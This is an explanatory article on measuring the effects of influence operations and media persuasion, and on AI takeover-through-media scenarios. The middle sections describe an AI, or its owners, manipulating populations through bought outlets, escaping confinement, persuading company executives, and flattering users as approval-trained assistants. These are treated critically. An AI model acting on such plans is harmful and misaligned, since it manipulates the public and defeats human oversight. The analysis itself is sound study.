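# AI influence operations over news and social media, compared with human-run propaganda

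## What is an influence operation, and how is its effect measured?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does, usually with the sponsor or the coordination hidden. States, political parties and hired firms have long run such operations with human staff, who write posts, create fake accounts to publish them and pitch stories to journalists. AI systems can now write fluent text, and operators use them for part of this work. Some writers on AI think a capable enough system, or a small group controlling one, might win over or buy up a country's media and steer its whole population. Judging that claim requires evidence of how much such campaigns change minds, which is much harder to measure than how much they publish.

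### Terms

Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) defines an influence operation as an attempt to sway public debate or political decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an example. Operators very likely based in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts for an "International Burke Institute", which claimed to have a street address in Israel and a roster of famous experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the site had copied 34 of them from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably.

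Propaganda is the wider term, covering any communication designed to advance a sponsor's cause, whether the sponsor is open or hidden and the content true or false. The Russian state broadcaster RT is an example with an open sponsor. Its ownership was already public when, according to UK Defence Journal's *Hostile states exploit UK journalists and social media*, the British government joined the United States in 2024 in calling it a mouthpiece of disinformation.

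A persona is an invented identity under which an operator posts or publishes. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts, invented "Jenna Abrams", and a website published a short article about "her" tweet on Kim Kardashian. A bot is a social media account run by software. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who wanted bots or something close to them, and who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

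A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text to write, translate and converse. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes Iranian operators who used a language model to write articles of 700 to 900 words for websites that posed as American, some progressive and some conservative. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions. An agent told to promote a petition might write the posts, log in to the accounts, publish, read the replies and try a different angle the next day.

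Ordinary political advertising differs from a covert operation because the advertiser is known. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence by two economists, describes a campaign for governor of Texas that bought television and radio time in the usual way but let researchers choose at random which markets got the advertisements early. Paid advertising can also be covert. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian contractor with close ties to the state, bought thousands of advertisements on Facebook and concealed who was behind them. Covert operations can also spread true information, and some of the most consequential have leaked genuine documents.

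A story can also move from one category to another. In September 2016 the openly Russian outlet Sputnik ran a long article on the already debunked theory that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton. The American site Breitbart picked it up, naming Sputnik as its source, and about two weeks later Donald Trump repeated the claim in a campaign speech. Nimmo thinks Trump probably got it from Breitbart. Most of Trump's listeners would not have known that a foreign state outlet had helped spread the story.

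### Effort, exposure and effect

In 2026 CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, published a report on how one might estimate the effects of foreign influence campaigns on the United Kingdom. It separates three quantities that news coverage tends to conflate. Effort is the resources and actions that go into a campaign. Exposure is how much of the campaign's output reaches its intended audience. Effect is any resulting change in that audience, such as in their beliefs, moods, votes or sense of what is normal.

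Effort is the easiest to count and the least informative, because a campaign can look formidable by number of posts even if it fades quickly or draws no outside response. In 2017 an operation on Polish Twitter produced 15,000 tweets within minutes, but traffic had fallen back to zero within a couple of hours. A pro-Chinese network that researchers named Spamouflage Dragon had hundreds of accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter when Nimmo wrote about it, but every reaction to its posts came from other members of the network.

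View counts at least concern an audience, but they can mislead. The best-known is 126 million, the number of American Facebook users who, according to press reports, could have seen IRA content between January 2015 and August 2017. Nimmo objects that this figure counts people who could have seen the content, doesn't show how often they saw it or how much the IRA's own fake accounts inflated its spread, and leaves out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube. Most such figures have similar problems. Adding the other platforms would not obviously help, because more of the IRA's 9 million-plus tweets were in Russian than in English. CREST adds that nobody knows how far bots inflate reach and engagement figures, and that platforms and many users have an incentive to look popular. It calls the use of these marketing metrics "highly limited and likely misleading".

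The SDA's case shows how quickly the numbers shrink from one stage to the next. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined earlier detections of more than 8,000 of the agency's Facebook advertisements with leaked account data, and estimated that the advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks in the European Union. That is about 15 clicks per advertisement. A click means only that somebody opened a page, and they may have left within seconds or not believed what they read.

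Surveys can also be used to estimate exposure, but people can only report the falsehoods they noticed. The House of Lords Library notes that no reliable statistics exist on the reach of deliberately shared disinformation, and instead cites a survey by the media regulator Ofcom, in which 41 per cent of British adults online said they had come across false information. That figure would miss any deception that worked. A newer complication is that machines also process online text. *IO Factory* (2026), a framework for simulating AI-run campaigns, proposes counting the exposure of people and of machines separately, because an operator can plant text for search systems and AI training data to pick up, whether or not a person ever visits the page.

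### The persuasion rate

For effect, the most useful single number comes from economics. In 2007 DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, introduced the persuasion rate: of the people who receive a message and would not otherwise have acted as it asks, the percentage who do so because of it. One compares a group T, which had access to the message, with a group C, which had little or none:

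$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $y$ is the share of each group who act (vote for the party, say), $e$ is the share who receive the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would act without the message. The formula follows from a simple model in which the message persuades a fraction $p$ of the recipients who would not otherwise act, so the persuasion rate is $f = 100p$. In either group, then, $y = y_0 + e\,p\,(1 - y_0)$. Subtracting this equation for C from the one for T, solving for $p$ and multiplying by 100 gives the formula.

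An invented example makes it concrete. Towns A and B are alike, with 1,000 voters each, all of whom vote. In A, 20 per cent of them receive a partisan television channel; in B nobody does. The party that the channel favours wins 41 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. So

$$f = 100 \times \frac{0.41 - 0.40}{0.20 - 0} \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.40} \approx 8.3$$

In numbers of people, 200 voters in A receive the channel, and 80 of them would have voted for the party anyway, which leaves 120 to win over. The party got ten extra votes, and 10 out of 120 is 8.3 per cent.

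The same result can seem large or small depending on the measure. One point of vote share seems modest, but the same effect expressed as a persuasion rate of 8.3 per cent seems larger. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a more extreme example, in which mailers raise turnout by one point. Because only a tenth of voters receive a mailer and 80 per cent would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50 per cent. A high persuasion rate can also mislead, since a message with a tiny audience persuades almost nobody.

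The rate also depends heavily on who counts as exposed. If only 5 per cent of town A had watched the channel, the same ten votes would imply a rate of 33 per cent. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate for Fox News is 3 to 8 per cent if the audience is everyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11 to 28 per cent if it is only those who watched for at least a full half-hour.

The formula rests on a crude model, which assumes that exposure is random and that the message works equally well on everybody. Researchers can rarely observe $y_0$, so they usually substitute $y_C$, which is fine as long as few people in the comparison group got the message or the effect is small. The formula also measures only the net effect, so voters whom the message repels cancel out some of those it wins. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) shows that the usual measure does not, in general, recover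 the true causal rate for any particular group. The measure is best treated as a common scale for comparing studies, accurate to within a factor of a few.

### The Breakout Scale

A persuasion rate requires a comparison group, and a covert campaign on an open platform seldom leaves one. Nimmo, who then led investigations at the analytics company Graphika, considered it impractical to measure changes of sentiment while an operation is still running. His alternative was to track something visible. A message has to land in front of a community before it can change anyone in it, and investigators can watch it pass from one community to the next. They look for the place where the operator planted the message and for each "breakout", when people outside the operation carry it somewhere new. The scale has six categories:

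1. The message stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or the operator plants it on several platforms and it spreads on none of them.
3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media report it.
5. A celebrity, politician or other prominent figure repeats it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence.

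The Polish operation, with its 15,000 tweets, belongs in Category One, the lowest. Investigators still use the scale, and OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) gives the same rating to a set of likely Chinese accounts on X. The Russian leak of 2016 is at the top of the scale. Russia's military intelligence service hacked the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party, and took thousands of emails. It then invented a "hacktivist" persona to release them and pitch them to journalists. WikiLeaks offered to host further leaks, saying they would have more impact there. The committee's chair and several senior staff eventually resigned.

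The Breakout Scale measures spread. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring behaviour, but Nimmo himself more carefully refers to potential impact. A politician may repeat a planted claim in a debate only for everyone to reject it, and even hostile coverage counts as a breakout.

The oddest entry in Category Six shows how much an operation's spread and its effect can differ. In May 2016 the IRA secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston on the same day, and the invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and around 60 counter-protesters turned up, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo keeps the high rating because an investigator who had found the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as an emergency. The rating is a sensible way to decide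 which operation to deal with first, but it is poor evidence that the Houston rallies moved public opinion.

The scale can also underrate an operation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns meant to go viral but is a poor fit for those meant to build relationships or settle into a community. For example, an operation that spent a year befriending forty local officials by private message might never rise above Category One.

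### Why effects are hard to establish

People choose what they watch, so the views of a channel's audience don't by themselves show whether the channel changed them. In DellaVigna and Kaplan's audience data, 37.5 per cent of those who watched Fox News called themselves Republicans, against 26.2 per cent of everyone else. The channel may have made some of them Republican, or Republicans may simply have preferred it. Social media users also choose whom to follow. When a Saudi royal adviser pushed hashtags against Qatar in 2017, the traffic was heavy, but the people sharing them seem mostly to have been Saudi supporters already. To separate persuasion from preference, researchers look for cases where chance decided who was exposed. They study towns whose cable company happened to add a channel early, or they persuade a campaign to randomise exposure, as in Texas, though covert operators don't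 cooperate in this way.

Influence operators often claim success. In a leaked promotional video described by Laine and Morozova (2024), the SDA boasts of "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks", which describes its effort rather than its effect. One of the STORM-2035 operators asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's efforts more impactful than Russia's or China's, although most of the operation's posts had received little or no engagement. Outsiders can also overstate an operation's success. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia examined more than 3,000 leaked SDA documents and concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated the agency's best-known campaign, a set of websites that imitated real newspapers. They also found that the agency had turned the countermeasures to its own advantage. Investigators have some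 stake in the importance of what they find, and Nimmo warns his colleagues against picking comparisons that flatter "their" operation.

What outsiders know about influence operations comes largely from data that social media companies supply, as Wanless (2020) notes in *On Disinformation*. CheckFirst could estimate clicks only because a leak happened to include 480 screenshots from Facebook's advertising tool. An AI company can read what an operator typed into its chatbot, but it depends on public counts to learn what happened after publication. Investigators also tend to arrive when an operation is well under way, without knowing what the operator wanted. The IRA may have regarded the quiet afternoon in Houston as a failure, or it may have counted any attendance as a success.

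Slow effects are the hardest to measure. CREST distinguishes acute effects, which follow a particular event, from chronic ones, which build up under repeated messages over years while wars, prices and domestic politics are also changing people's minds. In Cardiff University's *Foreign state disinformation campaigns too complex to be understood* (2026), the report's lead author, Martin Innes, says that without a better method governments are prone to both overestimate and underestimate the impact. A study that follows voters for a few weeks and finds nothing does not rule out a chronic effect. But anyone who claims a chronic effect still has to say what would have happened without the campaign, and over ten years that is much harder than comparing town A with town B.

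## How could an AI take over the media?

The most detailed version of the claim is a short story that opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a book about the future of AI by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. In the story, a secretive group inside a technology company, the "Omega Team", builds a superhuman AI called Prometheus and uses it to take over the world, largely through entertainment and news. Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), with a closing note in which Tegmark asks whether anything remotely like it could happen, and whether readers would want it to. The story is a thought experiment and can't show that the plan would work, but it spells out steps that other writers leave vague, so readers can judge whether each one is plausible.

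### The Omega story

Prometheus starts out slightly worse than its makers, the Omegas, at programming AI systems, but far faster. It redesigns itself repeatedly over one Friday, and by nightfall the Omegas put it to work making money. They begin with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay people small sums for tasks such as transcribing audio. Prometheus builds software that does the tasks under the names of invented people, and every dollar the Omegas spend on rented computers brings in more than two. They stop at about $1 million a day, because earning more would draw attention.

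The Omegas go into media next, partly for security. They don't know how Prometheus's goals might change as it improves, so they keep it off the internet. For the same reason, they won't sell computer games or other software it writes, since a program running on a customer's machine might help it escape. Films and text don't carry that risk. They are also valuable and need no factory, and the Omegas already have a later use in mind for a media company.

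They start with animated series to avoid questions about who the actors are. The first episode of each series is free and the rest cost 49 cents. Within a month the company offers dozens of series in all the major languages and earns $10 million a day. After two months it has overtaken Netflix, and after three it takes in more than $100 million a day, equivalent to over 200 million episodes at full price. Hired spokespeople repeat the official story that independent producers in remote places make the films. The story is partly true because real screenwriters are involved, though they know nothing of Prometheus.

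Within a year of the launch, the Omegas add news channels that are designed to lose money, with no fees or advertising. The channels pay journalists very well, cover local affairs that other outlets neglect, and expose real scandals. They often break stories first, crediting "citizen journalists" for what Prometheus found by monitoring the internet. In a politically divided country, the Omegas launch one channel for each faction, with owners who appear unconnected. Where they can, they use proxies to buy the most influential existing channels, then remove the advertisements and gradually bring in their own content. Competitors can't make a profit against a better-funded rival that charges nothing, so more and more networks sell their news channels, usually to a consortium that later turns out to belong to the Omegas.

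Where a government censors the press, they comply under the private slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." Prometheus advises them on which politicians to flatter, which to expose and whom to bribe.

For about two years, the Omegas do all this to gain trust. Then they gently begin to persuade people. Each faction's channel criticises the other side less harshly. Likeable characters from hostile countries appear in popular shows. Two rival nations each get a documentary with a more nuanced account of how their conflict began. Free online courses include "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and gives them a reason to watch the next.

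Support grows for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, military cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Together they weaken every existing centre of power, above all the state. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides in one country after another, with candidates Prometheus selected and groomed. An alliance of Omega companies eventually becomes something close to a world government.

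Even within the story, nobody could calculate a persuasion rate for the news channels, because the landslides are partly due to the Omegas' other activities. By this stage they also control firms that sell cheap solar panels and new drugs, employ laid-off workers on community projects, and donate generously to local politicians. Tegmark gives a "simple mathematical explanation" for the voters' good mood. The poorest half of the world had earned only about 4 per cent of global income, so the Omegas could win their votes by sharing a modest fraction of the profits. People whose town has just acquired a school and a clinic have a reason to vote for the party responsible, whatever news they watch. The few rulers who refuse to be bought fall to coups or uprisings.

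Throughout this version, Prometheus plans and advises, but the human Omegas make the decisions. In the book's fourth chapter, Tegmark considers what happens if Prometheus escapes its confinement and pursues its own goals. It could gain power in much the same way, by earning money, buying outlets and winning trust, and it would no longer need the precautions that kept the Omegas out of the software business. Viewers might notice little difference, since they don't know who runs the channel in either version. The versions differ in the controller's final goals and in whether any human could call off the plan.

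Both versions take the hard engineering for granted. In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of the book, Leonardo Impett complains that Tegmark neglects the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and says even less about AI's role in the economy. The second complaint matters more here because Prometheus has no serious rival. The story would be very different with five competing Omega teams, since others could flood the market with equally good films or use an equally good AI to trace who owns the channels.

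### Other versions, with and without a superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six capabilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is "social manipulation", which covers modelling people's psychology and persuading them. Bostrom gives three uses for it: winning human supporters, getting the people who guard a confined AI to let it out, and persuading states and organisations to adopt some course of action. The other five capabilities are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An economically productive AI could earn money and spend it on influence, which is how the Omegas begin in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*.

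According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts a capability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so a system somewhat better than the best advertising agency wouldn't qualify.

In Bostrom's main scenario, the AI itself is in control and the media play a minor part. The AI uses manipulation mostly while it prepares in secret, for instance to recruit human helpers, before it acts openly with technology it has invented. Bostrom says it might also take power by biasing the flow of information or hijacking politics, but that this could be needlessly slow. Elsewhere in the book, he describes a scenario where people are in control. He suggests that a country with an overwhelming technological lead might get other nations to disarm voluntarily by persuading most of their populations with a superbly designed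 propaganda campaign for global unity. This is essentially the Omega plan, which Tegmark's book described three years later, and both plans assume a superintelligence.

The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis asks whether a superintelligence might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no comparable gain in what it can control. Bostrom could reply that elephants can't negotiate, hire people or buy television stations. But the objection does expose a gap in his argument, because an AI might understand an electorate perfectly and still have no way to reach it, or find that no message would sway it enough.

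Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) is about ordinary software that helps people persuade one another, rather than a superintelligence. The tools include systems that analyse which messages work on whom, feeds that choose what a person reads, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Much of this already existed in weak form when he wrote, though his list also has two more speculative entries, drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that could convert one AI to another's cause. He also thought selective or biased reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news. This fits the Omegas' channels fairly well, since most of what they broadcast is true.

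In Kokotajlo's account, governments, companies and movements all use persuasion tools to convert outsiders and keep their own members loyal, and no single actor controls the tools. If every side had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change, but he expects larger movements to have better ones because they have more money and data. The result would be fewer, stronger and more uniform ideologies. Small advantages could be enough to cause this. He thinks it would be a big deal if a tool made a group's ideas spread 10 per cent better or its requests succeed 30 per cent more often.

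Kokotajlo expects slow progress, improving defences, and a real but not massive deterioration in public reasoning. He put only a 5 per cent chance on persuasion tools mattering more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. His subtitle asked about "AI takeover without AGI or agency", meaning without a human-level AI or one with goals of its own, but he later told readers that this wording was a mistake. He mostly describes people using AI to gain power over other people.

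Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, focuses on conversation rather than broadcasting. Barnes thought that people had probably exaggerated the effects of social media, and that attempts to change votes through brief contact had achieved little. A friend or spouse has much more influence, but no campaign can assign a charming companion to every voter. A chatbot could fill that role, and could be influential even without superhuman persuasive skill because people might spend so many hours with it.

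Barnes defines three levels of ability:

- A highly competent persuader talks to someone who knows that it is an AI, that it can fake video and that it may be lying. About half the time, that person still ends up trusting it above all other sources for the next few days.
- A companion bot forms an emotional bond with about half its users over some months. It then affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever runs it chooses the opinions.
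- An assistant bot is reliably right about things its users can check, so about half of them come to trust it on things they can't check. They also let it filter their news.

The assistant is the closest counterpart to the Omegas' channels because it too earns trust with accurate information and can then use that trust for something else.

Barnes gave the first a 15 per cent chance, and each of the other two a 30 per cent chance, of being technically possible at least a year before AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning, given about $100 million of effort on top of general progress. She called the numbers "very made-up". Researchers have since tested AI persuasion in experiments, so her definitions are now more useful than her percentages. Her calculation of how much practice a system could get is still instructive. At $20 an hour, a ten-minute conversation costs about $3.33,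 so $100 million would pay for 30 million conversations in which people talk to a system and then report their opinions, which is more practice than any human propagandist has ever had. Barnes cautions that what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe a month later, or what they act on.

In Barnes's account, an authoritarian state might press companies to promote its ideology through their AI companions, or a company might use its own bots to stir up opposition to regulation. It is also possible that nobody intends to persuade anyone. If developers train assistants on customer approval, the assistants will tend to tell people what they want to hear and so entrench their existing beliefs. This would be a serious problem for public life, but it is not a takeover, because it doesn't push the population in a chosen direction. Barnes judged the risk from persuasion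 to be perhaps ten times smaller than the risk from more standard alignment failures.

More recent essays disagree about how capable an AI would need to be to take over. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that being modestly more persuasive than humans is enough, because AI companies' chat products already reach almost a billion people. It also suggests a much shorter route, in which an AI gains control by winning over the executives of the company that built it and needs to persuade hardly anyone else. The essay argues that these executives would be receptive because they expect good things from AI and are fond of what they have made.

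*levels of superpersuasion* argues the opposite. A much stronger chess program will still lose to a mediocre player if it may use only half its pieces, and an AI limited to 500 words may fail to talk an ordinary person into something terrible, however clever it is. The two essays are partly compatible. If the number of words is what limits an AI, then an assistant that someone consults every day for years is in a much stronger position than an advertisement, and access to people through outlets or chat products is at least as important as eloquence.

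In TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, the AI is also in command, and its means include persuasion and long-range planning. A 2026 paper in *Science* describes the danger of AI swarms, in which many AI-run personas coordinate while posing as independent people. This danger requires neither a superintelligence nor a media company.

### The claim in six premises

These versions differ enough that some could be true and others false. The strongest claim, that an AI or its owners could steer whole populations through the media, depends on six premises.

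1. AI-made content wins large audiences. A producer with almost no costs can make something for every age group and language, watch what people like and improve it the same day. But other producers can use the same technology. If everybody can make excellent television cheaply, then excellent television gives no one an advantage, and viewers still have only so many hours in the evening.

2. Whoever controls the AI gains outlets or other means of distribution. News is a business in which a rich owner who doesn't mind losing money can outlast or buy competitors who do, and an AI company may not have to buy anything if people already get their information from its chatbot. On the other side, purchases leave records. Governments can block a sale or demand to know who the real buyer is, and the Omegas escape this only because Tegmark gives them excellent lawyers and rather incurious regulators.

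3. Audiences trust the content and do not notice the control. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the best reason to take this seriously. People tend to imagine a salesman, whom they can learn to distrust, whereas it would usually be in their interest to believe a very capable AI, and the open question is whether they would notice the occasional slant. However, a secret shared among lawyers, front companies and bribed officials in dozens of countries is hard to keep. One convincing leak could damage every channel at once, because the same hidden owner would explain them all.

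4. The content moves beliefs in a chosen direction, and the effects add up. As Barnes points out, no single message has to persuade anyone permanently. It is enough that people keep coming back before the last effect wears off. The difficulty is that they can also leave. If a conservative channel drifts towards the centre, some viewers may move to one that doesn't, and the channel then has a more moderate audience without having changed anybody's mind. There is an evolutionary argument too, which Barnes accepts, that humans who were easy for strangers to manipulate would have done badly, so one shouldn't expect simple tricks to work on most people.

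5. Changed beliefs become political power. In a close election a shift of a point or two can decide who governs, and a media owner who also chooses the candidates can hope for some gratitude afterwards. Yet many professed opinions are signs of group loyalty that people rarely act on. Politicians can turn on their patrons once in office. Courts and armies don't change hands with public opinion, and an autocrat may not need public opinion at all.

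6. Rivals and authorities fail to counter it. In the Omega story they fail because events move too fast and because the victims can't agree on what to oppose, as the right likes the tax cuts and the left likes the smaller armies. That is believable enough for a year or two. But a government doesn't have to win the argument in order to win. It can close a broadcaster, seize a data centre or arrest the owners, and the Omegas are themselves afraid that powerful governments would resort to kidnapping if they learned of Prometheus. Rival states and companies would presumably have capable AI systems of their own as well.

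The strong claim needs all six premises, so moderate doubts about each make it much less likely. If someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all six hold is $0.8^6$, or about 26 per cent. But the premises are certainly not independent. An AI that could make better films than Hollywood might also be good at hiding ownership, choosing candidates and anticipating regulators, so someone who believes in superintelligence can reasonably accept most of the premises together. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool that many competing groups have has reason to doubt most of them together, starting with the sixth.

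Less ambitious scenarios require much less. A hidden owner could tip one close election through a single trusted channel by having a small effect on a few thousand voters, and would have to hold off the authorities for no longer than the campaign. The gradual decline in public reasoning that Kokotajlo describes doesn't require a hidden owner, only that persuasion tools become somewhat better than the defences against them and that enough people are willing to use the tools.

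## How much do newspapers, radio and television change minds?

A hidden owner who hoped to tip a close election through one trusted channel would need to know how many votes it could change. Economists have estimated this by comparing places that did and didn't receive a channel for reasons that had little to do with politics. Their estimates range from a fraction of a percentage point to almost nine points.

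### Adding a channel

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996, with coverage well to the right of the other main television news. The channel needed local cable companies to carry it, often in place of another channel because their systems had limited room. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign, carried Fox News in 32.5 per cent of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in only 7.5 per cent. Similar neighbouring towns could therefore differ in whether they had the channel. DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it.

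About 35 per cent of American households could get Fox News in 2000, so "The Fox News Effect" estimates that the channel added only 0.15 to 0.2 points to the Republican vote share nationally, or about 200,000 votes. That is small compared with the 3.5-point rise in the Republican share between 1996 and 2000 in the towns studied. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, and Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, who wrote the paper, think Fox News was likely to have been decisive.

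The towns where Fox News arrived first had not been drifting Republican before the channel existed, either between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, so an earlier trend does not seem to explain the effect on votes. However, an earlier draft of the same paper reported no effect, which suggests that the result is somewhat sensitive to data and method. The persuasion rates for the channel's viewers are less certain than the effect on votes because they rest on audience data from only 568 towns.

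Fox News seems to have changed viewers' politics in general rather than their opinion of one candidate. In the two months before the 2000 election, two of its talk shows mentioned New York's Senate candidates, Hillary Clinton and Rick Lazio, 99 times and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. Yet Republicans gained about 0.7 points in the Senate races that the channel hardly covered, and their gain in New York was not clearly larger.

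The channel also influenced viewers who had had time to notice its slant. They had had four years by 2000, and the effect was no smaller in 2004. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest that people may not discount what biased sources tell them enough. If that is right, exposing a channel's hidden owner might reduce its influence less than hoped.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) relied on a different source of chance variation, a channel's position in the cable line-up. That position varies from place to place, and people watch a channel more when it has a better one.

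The pair checked that channel positions didn't follow local demographics or local satellite viewing. Satellite subscribers have a different channel line-up from their neighbours on cable. If cable companies gave Fox News a good position wherever people already liked it, nearby satellite households would also watch more of it, but they don't.

When a better channel position led viewers to watch an average of 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican vote share among them rose by 0.3 points. The average probably combines a few people who started watching regularly with many whose viewing didn't change at all, which may help explain why the effect looks large for little more than two extra hours of television a year.

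Yurukoglu also told the American Economic Association that removing a channel altogether would swing vote shares in later years by up to 6 or 7 per cent, more than he and Martin had expected. Nobody has observed such a removal, so this figure comes from a model of how people choose their news and how that news changes their views, and it is much less secure than the 0.3-point estimate.

In 1999, NTV was the only national television channel in Russia independent of the government, and a quarter of the population lived where they couldn't receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared that year's parliamentary election results in areas with and without the signal. NTV reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points.

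The Russian effect is at least twelve times as large as the American one. The most likely explanation is that Russian voters had weaker party loyalties and fewer sources of news. The government's party, Unity, was only a few months old, so nobody had a habit of voting for it, and people without NTV had to rely mostly on government-controlled channels. American voters in 2000 had long known both parties and had several other sources of television news. Within the United States, too, Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels.

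The main weakness of the Russian study is that the transmitters were not placed at random. The researchers adjusted for differences between areas, but only those they could observe. NTV belonged to Vladimir Gusinsky, a tycoon with political allies, so the study compares one partisan source with others rather than neutral news with propaganda. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001.

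A newspaper's owner can't assume that readers will move the way the paper leans. In *Does the Media Matter?*, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) randomly gave some people free subscriptions to the Washington Post and others to the more conservative Washington Times before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. Receiving either paper increased support for the Democrat, although people's political knowledge and stated opinions didn't measurably change. The experiment was small, so the result for the Washington Times in particular may be partly due to chance.

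### What the news covers and what it leaves out

Election results can show that a channel had an effect, but not what its viewers learned from it. Two political scientists, Broockman and Kalla, tried to find out by paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN (*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025). They studied 763 people, nearly all Republicans, who typically watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week and almost no CNN (Fortune, 2022). They paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and regularly quizzed them on what they had seen (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022). These viewers averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week through September 2020, or about 25 hours in total.

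The two channels differed in what they covered as well as in their opinions. CNN spent much more time on the severity of Covid-19, while Fox News implied that Joe Biden supported defunding the police. Fox News also portrayed postal voting as highly vulnerable to fraud, while CNN called it largely secure. Broockman and Kalla call this practice "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, defines as networks choosing what information to report based on whether it helps their side.

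Yale Alumni Magazine reports that, by the end, the CNN group was 6 points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better. It was 6 points less likely to believe that Biden would end police funding and 7 points more likely to support postal voting. Its members also thought less of Donald Trump and noticed more bias in Fox News. These changes are modest, but they occurred in committed viewers a few weeks before a presidential election, when one might have expected no change.

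Audiences have a hard time detecting filtering because every report they see can be accurate. Voters can't hold a president responsible for a failure they have never heard of, and they have no particular reason to suspect that they are missing something. The Omegas' slogan about telling the truth but not the whole truth describes the same method.

However, the CNN viewers did not change their party identification. Most went back to Fox News once the payments stopped, and many of the effects seem to have faded, though the later data are inconclusive. Participants could still watch Fox News during the experiment, and some recorded it for later, so the results partly reflect adding a second source rather than replacing the first. The payments and quizzes probably also made them watch more closely than people normally watch television.

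PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media have real power partly because their consumers don't want to watch alternatives. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* (2025), he and Kalla argue that a channel's nonpolitical qualities attract people who then form a habit of watching it, even though they don't fully share its slant. This gives some support to the order of events in Tegmark's story, in which entertainment comes first, then news, then persuasion. About one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, so the potential audience is large but still a minority.

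It is much easier to change what people think is true than what they want done about it. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run with Focus Online, which calls itself Germany's largest news portal. Readers who agreed to take part saw what appeared to be the normal homepage. Some got a true story that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and others got a false version in which it had risen. Afterwards, 68.5 per cent of those given the true story said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 per cent of those given the false one.

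That 33.3-point difference came from reading a few sentences on a screen. But the two groups felt equally safe walking alone after dark and gave about the same support to facial recognition in public places. Three more experiments, on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, produced the same pattern. The four experiments together had about 15,000 readers.

The researchers also ran the stories as paid advertising from TruthExpress.de, a news site they had invented. In the crime experiment this produced a difference of 23.7 points, about 70 per cent as large as the effect of the portal's own news. So advertising from a sponsor with no reputation had most of the influence on factual beliefs that an established newsroom's reporting had. Such advertising may not be hard to place, either. A major outlet promptly accepted a fabricated story that the team offered as an advertisement,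 and the researchers then dropped the purchase for ethical reasons.

These experiments measure how one short item affects people who answer questions right after seeing it. They can't rule out that years of false crime stories would make people more frightened and more willing to accept surveillance. But they do show that readers can believe a false story without adopting the political views its author presumably wanted to promote.

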